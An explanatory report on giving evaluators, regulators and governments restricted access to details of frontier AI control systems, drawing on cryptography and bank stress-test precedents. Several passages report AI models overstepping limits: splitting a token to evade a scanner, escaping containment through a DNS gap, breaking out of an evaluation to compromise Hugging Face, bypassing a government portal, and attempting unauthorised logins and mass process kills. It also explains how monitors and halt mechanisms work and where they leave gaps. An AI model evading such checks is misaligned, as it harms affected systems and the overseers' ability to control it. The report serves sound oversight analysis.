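# Restricted disclosure of AI control systems to evaluators, regulators and governments

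## What is disclosed, to whom, and why it is not shown in public

Companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, use control systems meant to keep those models from doing serious harm. Outsiders have good reason to ask whether these systems work, but they seldom see all the details because a full description would also help anyone trying to get around them. The usual compromise is restricted disclosure, in which the company gives details to named recipients who may not pass them on freely. Everyone else gets an edited account, or only a conclusion about whether the systems work.

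OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that a central system called Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and when it finds a serious enough problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The job continues until it next requests inference, which means asking the servers to run the model and produce more output. The inference software then checks whether the job still has permission, finds it marked as terminated, and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse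 all inference requests until it is back.

To believe this, an outsider would need to see timestamped logs of real halts, including the slowest ones, the code that checks permissions, and a list of every route by which a job can get output from a model, to confirm that none of them bypasses the check. A log of stopping times gives an attacker almost nothing, and OpenAI has already published the 35-second figure and its cause. The list of routes is more sensitive, because if one of them still lacks the check, the list shows an attacker where to go. The rules the monitor uses to decide that a job looks suspicious are just as sensitive.

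The attacker can also be an AI model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at run time, so the scanner never processed the whole string. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around it.

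### Control systems and their kinds

A control system is any mechanism meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Misuse filters block dangerous user requests or model answers, such as help with a biological weapon. Monitors check a model's actions, and often the reasoning it writes down first, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Containment limits what a model can access. For research, OpenAI layers a restricted software environment (a sandbox), a virtual machine and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Protection of model weights keeps thieves from copying the numbers that make up a trained model. Halt mechanisms, such as Control Room, stop a model that is already running.

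The 35-second figure is easy to misread because it counts only from when a person or system orders a halt, and a monitor has to notice trouble first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stop the run if staff cannot clear the flag in that window. A model could therefore misbehave for half an hour before the 35 seconds began, even with every part working as designed.

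### Four questions for an evaluator

An evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the company that examines its models or control systems, may want to know whether a mechanism exists, whether it works, whether it covers everything it should, or whether the mechanism inspected is the one in use. Confirming one of these does little to establish the others.

The easiest thing to establish is that a shutdown mechanism exists, since a witness can inspect the code or watch it halt a system once. But this does not show that the mechanism will work when needed. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September 2026, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports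 that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not follow, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI announced Control Room about seven weeks after that. An evaluator would have to find out whether it would have done better, and the answer depends partly on when timing starts. OpenAI's own page, *Control Room*, counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", while 凤凰网 counts them from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. The difference is probably trivial if a monitor sends the order automatically, but it may matter if an engineer has to find the right person at night.

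OpenAI wrote that Control Room connects every research inference workload, but the refusal of requests when Control Room itself fails applies more narrowly. 凤凰网 reported that it applied to all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI was still extending it to other research. The company's public services run on a different, more centralised set-up with its own means of taking a model down. Between research and public release, employees use a new model for their real work, outside the sandbox. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and that OpenAI describes the move as a large change in risk. An evaluator would want to know which halt mechanism applies at that point and how fast it is.

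Whether the inspected system is the one in use gets less attention than it deserves. OpenAI is still working on the 35-second delay, so the Control Room that someone examines in November may well differ from the one running in spring. Even careful tests don't exactly reproduce real use. When OpenAI tested new safeguards on its long-running model, it replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and it noted that the model would not always repeat the same act because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.

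### Why a public demonstration settles little

OpenAI could start a job in front of journalists, halt it and let them time the shutdown. That would show that the mechanism exists and that it worked once. But the company would have chosen the job, the hour, the server load and the reason for the halt, so a success would not show whether the mechanism works in untested cases. OpenAI has made the same point about its own testing, saying that test conditions never fully match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

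Repeating the demonstration provides limited assurance. If the company staged thirty halts, a mechanism that fails one time in ten would pass all thirty about 4 per cent of the time. That figure assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real emergencies, which staged trials are not. The failure of 20 September happened during ordinary training, after a model found a hole that its operators did not know about.

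A related weakness of a summary of results is that readers cannot check its judgments for themselves. In the replay test, OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. That label may be right, but readers can question it only because the company also published examples. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to computing environments that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and only a time-out prevented this.

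### Three reasons for withholding details

Companies give several reasons for keeping such material back, and the reasons do not justify the same amount of secrecy.

One reason to withhold detail is robustness, because the detail would help someone defeat the control. This is a much stronger reason to keep it from possible attackers than from an evaluator who has agreed to confidentiality, although each extra person who knows it could leak it. The reason also weakens once a company has closed a hole, because a description of the hole then loses most of its value to an attacker. For example, OpenAI published an account of the DNS gap after adding blocks at two independent layers.

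Public safety is a separate reason for secrecy, because some information is dangerous whether or not the control survives disclosure. For example, evaluators may switch a filter off to find out how much a model could help with a weapon. Publishing the model's answers would do harm even if the company replaced the filter the next day. Records of some cybersecurity tests are dangerous in the same way. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing of cyber risks, when they broke out of an internal evaluation in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A complete log of such an episode could show others how to carry out a similar attack. Public safety can justify keeping such material secret for a long time and showing it only to evaluators who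 need it for their particular question.

Commercial advantage is another reason for not publishing these details, though it is unrelated to public safety. Competitors would like to know how a monitor works and what it costs to run. That is a fair reason to forbid an evaluator by contract from passing the information on, but a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator with a duty of confidence.

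In practice, the reasons for withholding information are hard to separate. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, but The Next Web noted that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. A rival might use that share to estimate costs, and an attacker might conceivably use it too. An evaluator would want it because it bears directly on coverage. Outsiders can only guess why it is missing. A company has an obvious incentive to cite safety when withholding commercial secrets or embarrassing information, since safety justifies more secrecy than other reasons do.

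### Four audiences

The public mostly receives policies. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that defines dangerous levels of capability, partly so that researchers and the public can see which controls it says it will implement, as Fortune (2026) reported. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires model builders to disclose their protocols for managing risk, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI responds to that law, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in a separate public document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document applies to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to models in internal use, where the concern is that a model might get round oversight. In announcing it, OpenAI said that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, but readers of a legal compliance document are least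 likely to learn about those additional practices.

Such documents set out for the public what a company has promised. The public learns how the controls performed from system cards, which summarize test results and accompany a new model, and from incident reports. The company largely decides how much of this information to release. 日本時事新聞 reported that any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication and that an internal safety advisory group settles any disagreement about publishing it.

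Private evaluators see more, on terms they negotiate with the company. OpenAI brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After the Hugging Face break-in, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, issued investigation reports under their own names. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's internal inquiry, and an adviser's findings normally reach the public through the client.

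A home regulator, the authority with legal power over a company where it is based, can demand things that a private evaluator has to ask for. It usually receives documentation. The EU is a foreign regulator for an American company, but it can set conditions for anyone who sells there. CIO Dive noted that under the EU's code of practice, developers prepare technical documentation for EU officials to review. Testing by governments is less settled. OpenAI has urged governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

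A foreign state without that kind of market power generally gets what the public gets, plus a notice if an incident has affected it, though the notice can be slow. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patient records, and some of the evidence for that statement is presumably in its own logs.

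### Risk reports and safety cases

Companies make most of their argument to these audiences in two kinds of document, risk reports and safety cases. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is more demanding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator.

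A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an entire AI system, the objective might be a numerical limit, such as the one Buhl and colleagues use only as an illustration, a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least a thousand people. For the halt mechanism alone, the objective could be that no research job produces output more than 35 seconds after an order to stop. The argument would be that every request passes through the permission check and that the check refuses any request whose permission is unclear. The evidence would be code, logs and drill results, and the scope would be the present version of OpenAI's research infrastructure, excluding the public products. A company that divided its safety case this way could publish everything except the evidence and show the evidence to a reviewer in confidence.

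Nobody has yet produced an AI safety case to the standard of aviation or nuclear power, where safety cases are routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called them an "aspirational north star", but argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a safety case may be long, technical and not fully public, which makes it difficult for third parties to tell whether a regulator is reviewing it properly. They suggest that the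 regulator publish its review guidance, explain individual decisions or be audited itself.

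## When secrecy makes a control system stronger

A developer that shows the evidence behind its safety case only to a confidential reviewer assumes that wider disclosure would weaken the control. Cryptographers have distrusted that assumption since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published two articles on military ciphers. The second of his six rules, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy learns its method. Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* also gives a shorter version by the mathematician Claude Shannon: "The enemy knows the system." Only the key, a short value that sender and recipient share, then has to stay secret.

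The rule is needed because cipher systems reach the enemy through mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering (working out a design from a finished copy), as the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains. If the enemy learns the design of an army's cipher machine, the army has to build new machines for every unit, but it can replace a compromised key by picking another one. Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like.

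The principle tells the designer to assume that the enemy has the design. It doesn't require the design to be public, though people often read it that way. A developer could follow it strictly and publish nothing, as long as the control would work without the secrecy. The secrecy is then extra protection, and the developer may not count it among the reasons why the control is safe. A reviewer can apply this to a safety case by striking out every step that depends on the attacker's ignorance and checking whether the argument still holds.

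### What plays the part of the key

Some AI controls pass that check easily. When OpenAI's halt mechanism, Control Room, breaks down, it makes the servers refuse requests, and knowing this does not help anyone get a request through. Encryption of stored model weights relies on an actual key. Misuse filters and monitors are harder cases because they are usually trained models themselves and make mistakes on some inputs. A person who knows about those mistakes can exploit them without having to guess a secret random number. Thresholds, test sets and monitoring schedules are the closest things these controls have to a key, but some resemble one much more than others.

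A threshold is the score at which a monitor alerts staff to an action, for example 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The company can change the threshold in minutes, as it could change a cryptographic key. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values that all work equally well, while perhaps a few dozen thresholds are sensible, and the choice among them affects how well the monitor works. Lowering the threshold overwhelms staff with false alarms, and raising it lets more bad actions through. Keeping the threshold secret probably helps a little, but a safety case should not rely on it.

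A test set is the collection of prompts or tasks a company uses to check its controls. Keeping the test set secret protects the measurement more than the control. If the tests leak into a model's training data, the model may pass them without behaving any better elsewhere. The company can write new tests, at some expense, but then it has trouble comparing the new scores with the old ones.

A random monitoring schedule comes closest to a key. Suppose, again with invented figures, that staff read 5 per cent of an AI agent's work sessions, chosen by a random number generator. The company can publish both the rate and the method. An agent that misbehaves in twenty sessions faces a 64 per cent chance that staff will read at least one of them, and knowing the rule does not reduce that chance. The company only has to keep the next draw secret until staff have read the chosen sessions. A fixed schedule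 would lose most of its value as soon as anyone learned it.

### What a company can change after a leak

After a leak, a company can replace its thresholds and random draws immediately, and its test sets within weeks or months. It can also repair a particular flaw. But it cannot quickly change anything that follows from how the control works, such as the kinds of behaviour a monitor cannot observe or the routes by which jobs reach a model, because that requires redesigning the system.

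Some losses cannot be reversed. A thief who has copied model weights keeps the copy, and nobody can take back dangerous biological knowledge once it has spread. A published description of a control can also end up in later models' training data, in which case the models being controlled have in effect read it. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if its design is public, did not have to account for this risk because a cipher cannot learn from a description of itself.

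How long a secret takes to replace is therefore a better guide to what an evaluator may see than the sensitivity label a company puts on a document. If the company could replace a secret in a week, sharing it in confidence risks about a week of exposure. Sharing a secret that the company could never replace calls for much stricter terms. Relying on such a secret also suggests a weakness in the control itself, because every employee who leaves still knows it.

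### Swire's model of disclosure

Kerckhoffs's principle does not settle whether a company should publish a design that is less robust than a good cipher. Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, addressed that question. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) contrasted the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' slogan that loose lips sink ships. His article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* resolves the conflict by comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The defenders include the designers, everyone else who uses the same system, and outside experts who might find and report a flaw. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical", since Swire ranks the factors as high or low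 without giving them numbers.

The computer experts' slogan, "there is no security through obscurity", fits cases where attackers would soon discover the details anyway and many outsiders are able and willing to suggest repairs. Soldiers say "loose lips sink ships", which fits a convoy's sailing time because an enemy cannot easily find it out and no outside expert could improve it.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between, and Swire's conditions help show where. Secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit covered with leaves may well stop the first intruder, but it does little against the tenth if the others watched. Secrecy becomes less valuable as the number of attacks rises, as attackers learn more from each attempt, and as they share what they have learned. It becomes more valuable if the defender can change the defence between attacks. Secrecy does little to protect widely sold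 software, because an attacker can try it thousands of times on a private machine and post the results. It works well for surveillance, since the target learns little from any one conversation about whether somebody is listening.

Controls at the same company can call for different levels of secrecy. Secrecy about a misuse filter on a public chatbot is unlikely to last, because large numbers of people can test the filter and compare notes. Secrecy about a monitor that watches a model inside a company is more likely to last, as with surveillance, provided the model gets no sign of what raised an alarm. An approval system that visibly refuses an action does give the model such signs, and OpenAI found that its long-running model could learn such a system's blind spots.

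Swire had concluded that there was no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected by asking Swire whether he knew if someone had hacked him that day, or if someone had stolen his chair. The objection is a good one, but it does not invalidate the model. A defender who never notices an attack learns nothing from it and cannot change the defence afterwards, while the attacker keeps learning. This is a reason to include the chance of detection explicitly in the calculation.

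Swire argued in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that a company's incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent assessments, one of security and one of competition. A developer might therefore keep a design secret to protect itself from competitors, even where outside review would make the design safer.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. An attacker tries repeatedly to get past a control that has one flaw. Each try succeeds with probability p, and the company independently catches the attacker on each try with probability d. The contest ends as soon as either happens, and a success counts even if the company catches the attacker on the same try.

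A try leaves the contest open only if the attacker neither succeeds nor gets caught, which has probability (1−p)(1−d). It therefore ends the contest with probability 1−(1−p)(1−d), or p+d−pd. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being stopped is the share of those endings that contain a success:

p / (p + d − pd)

If d is 0.05, the attacker can expect about twenty tries before getting caught. Under full secrecy p is 0.01, and the attacker wins with probability 0.01/0.0595, or 0.17. Publishing the design looks reckless on these figures, because it raises p to 0.2 and the attacker's probability of winning to 0.2/0.24, or 0.83.

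But publication also brings in reviewers, who may find the flaw in time for the company to repair it before any attack. If a repaired control is safe and the probability of a timely repair is 0.7, the risk is 0.3 × 0.83, or 0.25, which is still higher than under secrecy. If the probability is 0.9, the risk falls to 0.08 and publication is the better choice.

Restricted review falls between full secrecy and publication. A few chosen reviewers find the flaw with probability 0.5, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the details leak to the attacker. The risk is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 0.83), or 0.12. This is lower than the risk under full secrecy. It is also lower than the risk under publication if public review repairs the flaw with probability 0.7, but not if that probability is 0.9.

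At this rate of detection, the ranking depends mainly on the probability of repair. Publication becomes safer than full secrecy once public review repairs the flaw more than about 80 per cent of the time, and safer than restricted review at about 86 per cent. The probability of a leak matters less, although leaks usually dominate arguments about access. It would have to reach about 25 per cent before restricted review became as risky as full secrecy. Weak reviewers would raise the risk by a similar amount. If they repaired the flaw only three times in ten, restricted review would carry a risk of 0.16, barely lower than with no review.

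Changing the rate of detection can reorder everything, as Aitel's objection suggests it should. The table keeps all the other numbers fixed.

| Chance of catching the attacker on each try | Full secrecy | Restricted review | Publication, repair 0.7 | Publication, repair 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.117 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | 0.459 | 0.299 | 0.100 |

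Full secrecy works better than publication when the company catches half of all attempts, because an attacker who starts out ignorant gets only about two tries on average. If the company catches only one in a thousand, the same attacker has time to find the flaw anyway, and publication works better even with the weaker public review. This is a numerical example of Swire's condition about the number of attacks.

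Having several attackers has a similar effect, because a repair stops all of them at once, while secrecy has to hold against each one. If ten attackers work separately and detection is back at 0.05, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.84 under full secrecy, 0.43 under restricted review, and 0.30 under publication with a repair probability of 0.7.

The model makes publication look better than it is by assuming that reviewers finish before anyone attacks, that repairs are perfect, and that publishing the design does not make the attacker harder to catch. But it also leaves out a benefit of publication by assuming that nobody learns anything useful for the next control. A company arguing for secrecy should at least state its estimate of the repair probability. Some evidence on that probability comes from several designs that governments and firms once kept secret and outsiders later examined.

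### Hiding the examiner's test

So far, the company has held a secret that outsiders want. With a test, the examiner often hides the questions from the company, which might otherwise game the test by improving its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

Economists have studied this question for bank stress tests, which estimate how much money large banks would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began running these tests after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) examined whether a regulator should reveal the models behind such a test. In their analysis, banks game the test if they know the models, but secrecy can deter them from investments that would benefit society, because they fear failing the test.

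In an invented example, a bank is considering a sound lending programme that would earn it 2 million dollars. The regulator's hidden test has a 0.3 probability of wrongly failing the bank, which would cost it 10 million. The expected penalty of 3 million exceeds the profit, so the bank doesn't lend, although the loans are good. If the regulator publishes the model behind the test, the bank can check beforehand and lend whenever the programme would pass. But it can also search for bad loans that the model wrongly rates as good.

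The regulator can also keep the test hidden and make it easier. If the chance of a wrongful failure falls to 0.1, the expected penalty is 1 million and the bank lends. But an easier test also passes some banks that should fail. Leitner and Williams showed that an easier test can fix the underinvestment, but that some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. In an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2017) found that a regulator free to set the pass mark should not keep the model fully secret if it is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics. The best policy can thus be to reveal only part of the model.

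The same trade-off plausibly applies to AI developers. A company that knows the exact questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge could train its model to refuse those questions and little else. If it knows nothing about the test, it might make the model refuse ordinary medical questions too, to be safe. Publishing the subjects and the passing standard while keeping the questions secret would reduce both problems, though not remove them. Some governments already use classified benchmarks for AI.

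### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Fed has partly disclosed the models behind its bank stress test. The test uses twenty-one component models to project each bank's losses, revenues and capital over nine quarters of an imagined recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and since 2020 the test results have helped determine how much of it each bank must hold. Until 2018 the Fed described the models only broadly. In 2019 it added information on certain equations and key variables and began to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), but it still did not reveal the models in full.

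Banks wanted the Fed to disclose more about its stress test. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the test, and banking associations sued the Fed the same month. They complained that opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish every model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with the assumptions, the known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It would also invite comments each year on the recession scenario and on any material change to the models (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025).

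The Fed expected publication to make the test more accountable and increase confidence in its fairness. It also expected academics, analysts and banks to suggest improvements, banks to plan their capital better, and investors to judge banks' risks more accurately. Miran (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test had been obscure since it began and had never received the scrutiny that disclosure would bring. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also complained of large swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal.

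Michael Barr, another governor, cast the only vote against. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gave ten reasons, several of which would apply to almost any test. Barr warned that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and would temporarily adjust their balance sheets for the test. They would object to whatever raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour, so public comment would tend to push requirements down. Yearly consultation would slow changes to the models. Banks might also neglect their own risk management and copy the Fed's, producing a "model monoculture" in which every bank misses the same danger.

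One-sided comments are a serious problem for the worked example above, which assumed that public reviewers look for the flaws that matter. In banking, the reviewers with the most money and expertise are the banks being tested. The Fed also hoped to hear from academics and financial analysts, but they have less to gain from reading twenty-one models closely.

Barr's largest figure measures the effect of changing the Fed's models, which would have occurred even if the Fed had kept the new ones secret. He calculated that the new credit, market and operational-risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point on the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly 115 billion dollars. The Fed said that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this, which Barr doubted. The effect relevant to disclosure is gaming, and Barr complained that the Fed acknowledged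 gaming would increase but did not try to quantify it.

The proposal still left some uncertainty in the test. For instance, the Fed would choose the fall in the five-year Treasury yield each year from a published range of 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. It considered a more predictable fixed fall of 2.5 points but preferred to keep some flexibility. It also proposed to move its snapshot of the banks' balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September, to leave time for comments on the scenario. If the Fed publishes a scenario only after the snapshot, banks cannot rearrange their balance sheets to suit its exact values. They can still prepare for the published range, and Barr argued that the limits on scenarios would make gaming the test easier.

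In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) saw this as the stagnation he had predicted, since requirements would rest on outdated results. The delay could equally be a one-off effect of moving to the new system. Another delay would be stronger evidence of stagnation.

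The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. The rules stay close to the proposal, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count. That should make it somewhat harder to prepare for a single known shock. Evidence on whether banks are gaming the published models will take several years to collect, and a mild economy could hide any gaming for longer.

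Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, reportedly wants to stop using the test to set capital requirements and make it a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. This would remove much of the banks' case for seeing the models, which is strongest when a hidden formula determines how much capital they must hold. An AI developer would have a similar case for seeing a secret test if a regulator used it to decide whether the developer could release a model, and a weaker case if the regulator used it only to decide where to look next.

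Barr also objected that the Fed published the full documentation along with the proposal, before the public had commented on whether publishing it was wise. He noted that if the comments had shown that disclosure did more harm than good, the Fed could not have undone it until the models changed materially. An examiner of AI systems can start with a hidden test and publish it later, but will need a new test to restore secrecy after that.

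## What happened to systems that were evaluated in secret

In the worked example above, a few reviewers working in confidence found the flaw half the time, but that figure was only an illustration. Real evidence is scarce because outsiders can check a closed evaluation only if the design later becomes public or someone reconstructs it from a finished product. Both have happened in cryptography. What went wrong varied a good deal between cases, and in one of them the main problem was that nobody could explain an innocent choice.

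### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would give private users strong encryption while still letting police with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the US government. At the start of each encrypted session the chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained an encrypted copy of the session's key. Two federal agencies each held half of what the police needed to decrypt it.

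Few cryptographers would trust a cipher they could not see, so the government offered outside experts access to this one and asked them to report their findings publicly. A spokeswoman for NIST, the US standards institute, said it had invited eleven people and six had declined. Those who accepted needed a security clearance and could not reveal how the cipher worked. The five came from Sandia National Laboratories, Georgetown University and three companies. One of the companies, AT&T, planned to sell a telephone encryption device containing the chip, and its reviewer was working on that device.

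*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes generous access for the five reviewers of the Skipjack cipher. At a meeting from 21 to 23 June, Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented its results. Dorothy Denning then ran tests at the NSA, whose staff helped to program them, and Stephen Kent compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew. The report came out on 28 July, 37 days after the first meeting. The reviewers acknowledged that this was too little time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they mainly examined how the NSA had done its own. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year.

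Brickell and colleagues found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a method faster than trying every key, and they expected trying every key to remain impractical for 30 to 40 years. They based this forecast on the length of the key. At 80 bits, it was 24 bits longer than the key of DES, the standard cipher of the day, so a full search would take 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much work. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, that search would become as cheap as a DES search was in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

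The reviewers also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, so the cipher met Kerckhoffs's principle. The government had other reasons to keep Skipjack classified. One was that anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that worked with genuine Clipper chips but gave the police no usable LEAF.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, managed this without learning how the cipher worked. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalled that the NSA gave him a card containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results. Studying most of the system required classified information, so he chose to study how the chips forced people to send the LEAF, which he could test with the card.

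A receiving chip could not check most of the LEAF, because it did not know the sender's serial number or the key stored in the sender's chip. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short value that depends on the session key and some other data. A random string therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a sender could test strings on their own chip until one passed. The sender could then communicate normally with any Clipper user, while a wiretapper who unlocked the LEAF would find random bits. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured about 38 milliseconds for an encryption call to the card. If testing a LEAF took the same time, 65,536 tries would take a little over forty minutes, which is slow for a telephone call but manageable for e-mail.

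Blaze wrote his paper in April 1994, about nine months after the interim report, and the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page. He credited Ken Shirriff with suggesting publicly in January that someone might defeat the checksum by brute force. In June NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of providing secure communications that authorised wiretaps could still access. That was true for users who did not alter their devices, but the police were worried about users who would.

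The five reviewers knew about the LEAF's structure from NSA briefings, but they had been invited to evaluate the cipher, and they left the rest of the system to a later report because parts of it were still being designed. Anyone who took their answer as a verdict on Clipper as a whole would have been badly misled. Their verdict on the cipher held up. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper, and Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found a shortcut that worked against a version with 31 of its 32 steps but not against the full cipher. One step is a thinner margin than the reviewers' confident wording suggested, but they had answered the question correctly in five weeks.

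### TETRA's shortened key

The people who evaluated the encryption in TETRA, a European radio standard, probably knew about its worst weakness all along. Police forces, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure use TETRA in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Manufacturers could obtain the algorithms only if they signed a confidentiality agreement and counted as "bona fide" parties, according to the slides for *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Meijer and Bokslag, 2023). Meijer and Bokslag thought the strongest adversaries had probably stolen the specifications anyway or got them through manufacturers in their own countries.

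Philips Crypto, a Dutch firm, developed the TEA1 algorithm in 1996 and 1997 for ETSI's expert group on algorithms. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, reports that only other members of the group evaluated it. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but effectively reduces it to 32 bits. One of its developers said that export approval required the reduction, and that the reduction was in ETSI's specification and plain to see in the code.

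Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue eventually reconstructed the algorithms by reverse engineering. *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*, in Critical Comms, reports that they cracked a TEA1 key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. At the same speed, a real 80-bit key would take 2⁴⁸ minutes, or more than 500 million years. An attacker with the key can also transmit, which is alarming because some industrial sites use TETRA to send commands to machines.

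Midnight Blue reported its findings on TETRA to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and spent a year and a half warning affected parties privately. It announced five vulnerabilities on 24 July 2023 and released the reconstructed code on 9 August, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023). The accompanying paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), was the first public in-depth security analysis of TETRA, some 26 years after TEA1 was designed. ETSI published the algorithms only after that. Cryptographers have since begun to study the other algorithms in the open. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms*, for example, examines TEA3.

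Midnight Blue calls the deliberately shortened key a backdoor, while ETSI attributes it to export rules. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, an ETSI representative said that export controls had constrained TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 alike, and that the people running the TETRA project did not know about the reduced key until they received the software in confidence.

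Giving the evaluators more access would have changed nothing, since anyone who could read the code could see the problem. The electricity and railway companies that relied on TEA1 could not read it. No repair was being prepared in secret, so these users remained exposed for as long as ETSI did not disclose that the key was 32 bits. ETSI could have argued that an announcement would also inform attackers, but attackers with the resources to steal a specification did not need the announcement.

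### EUCLEAK and the Common Criteria

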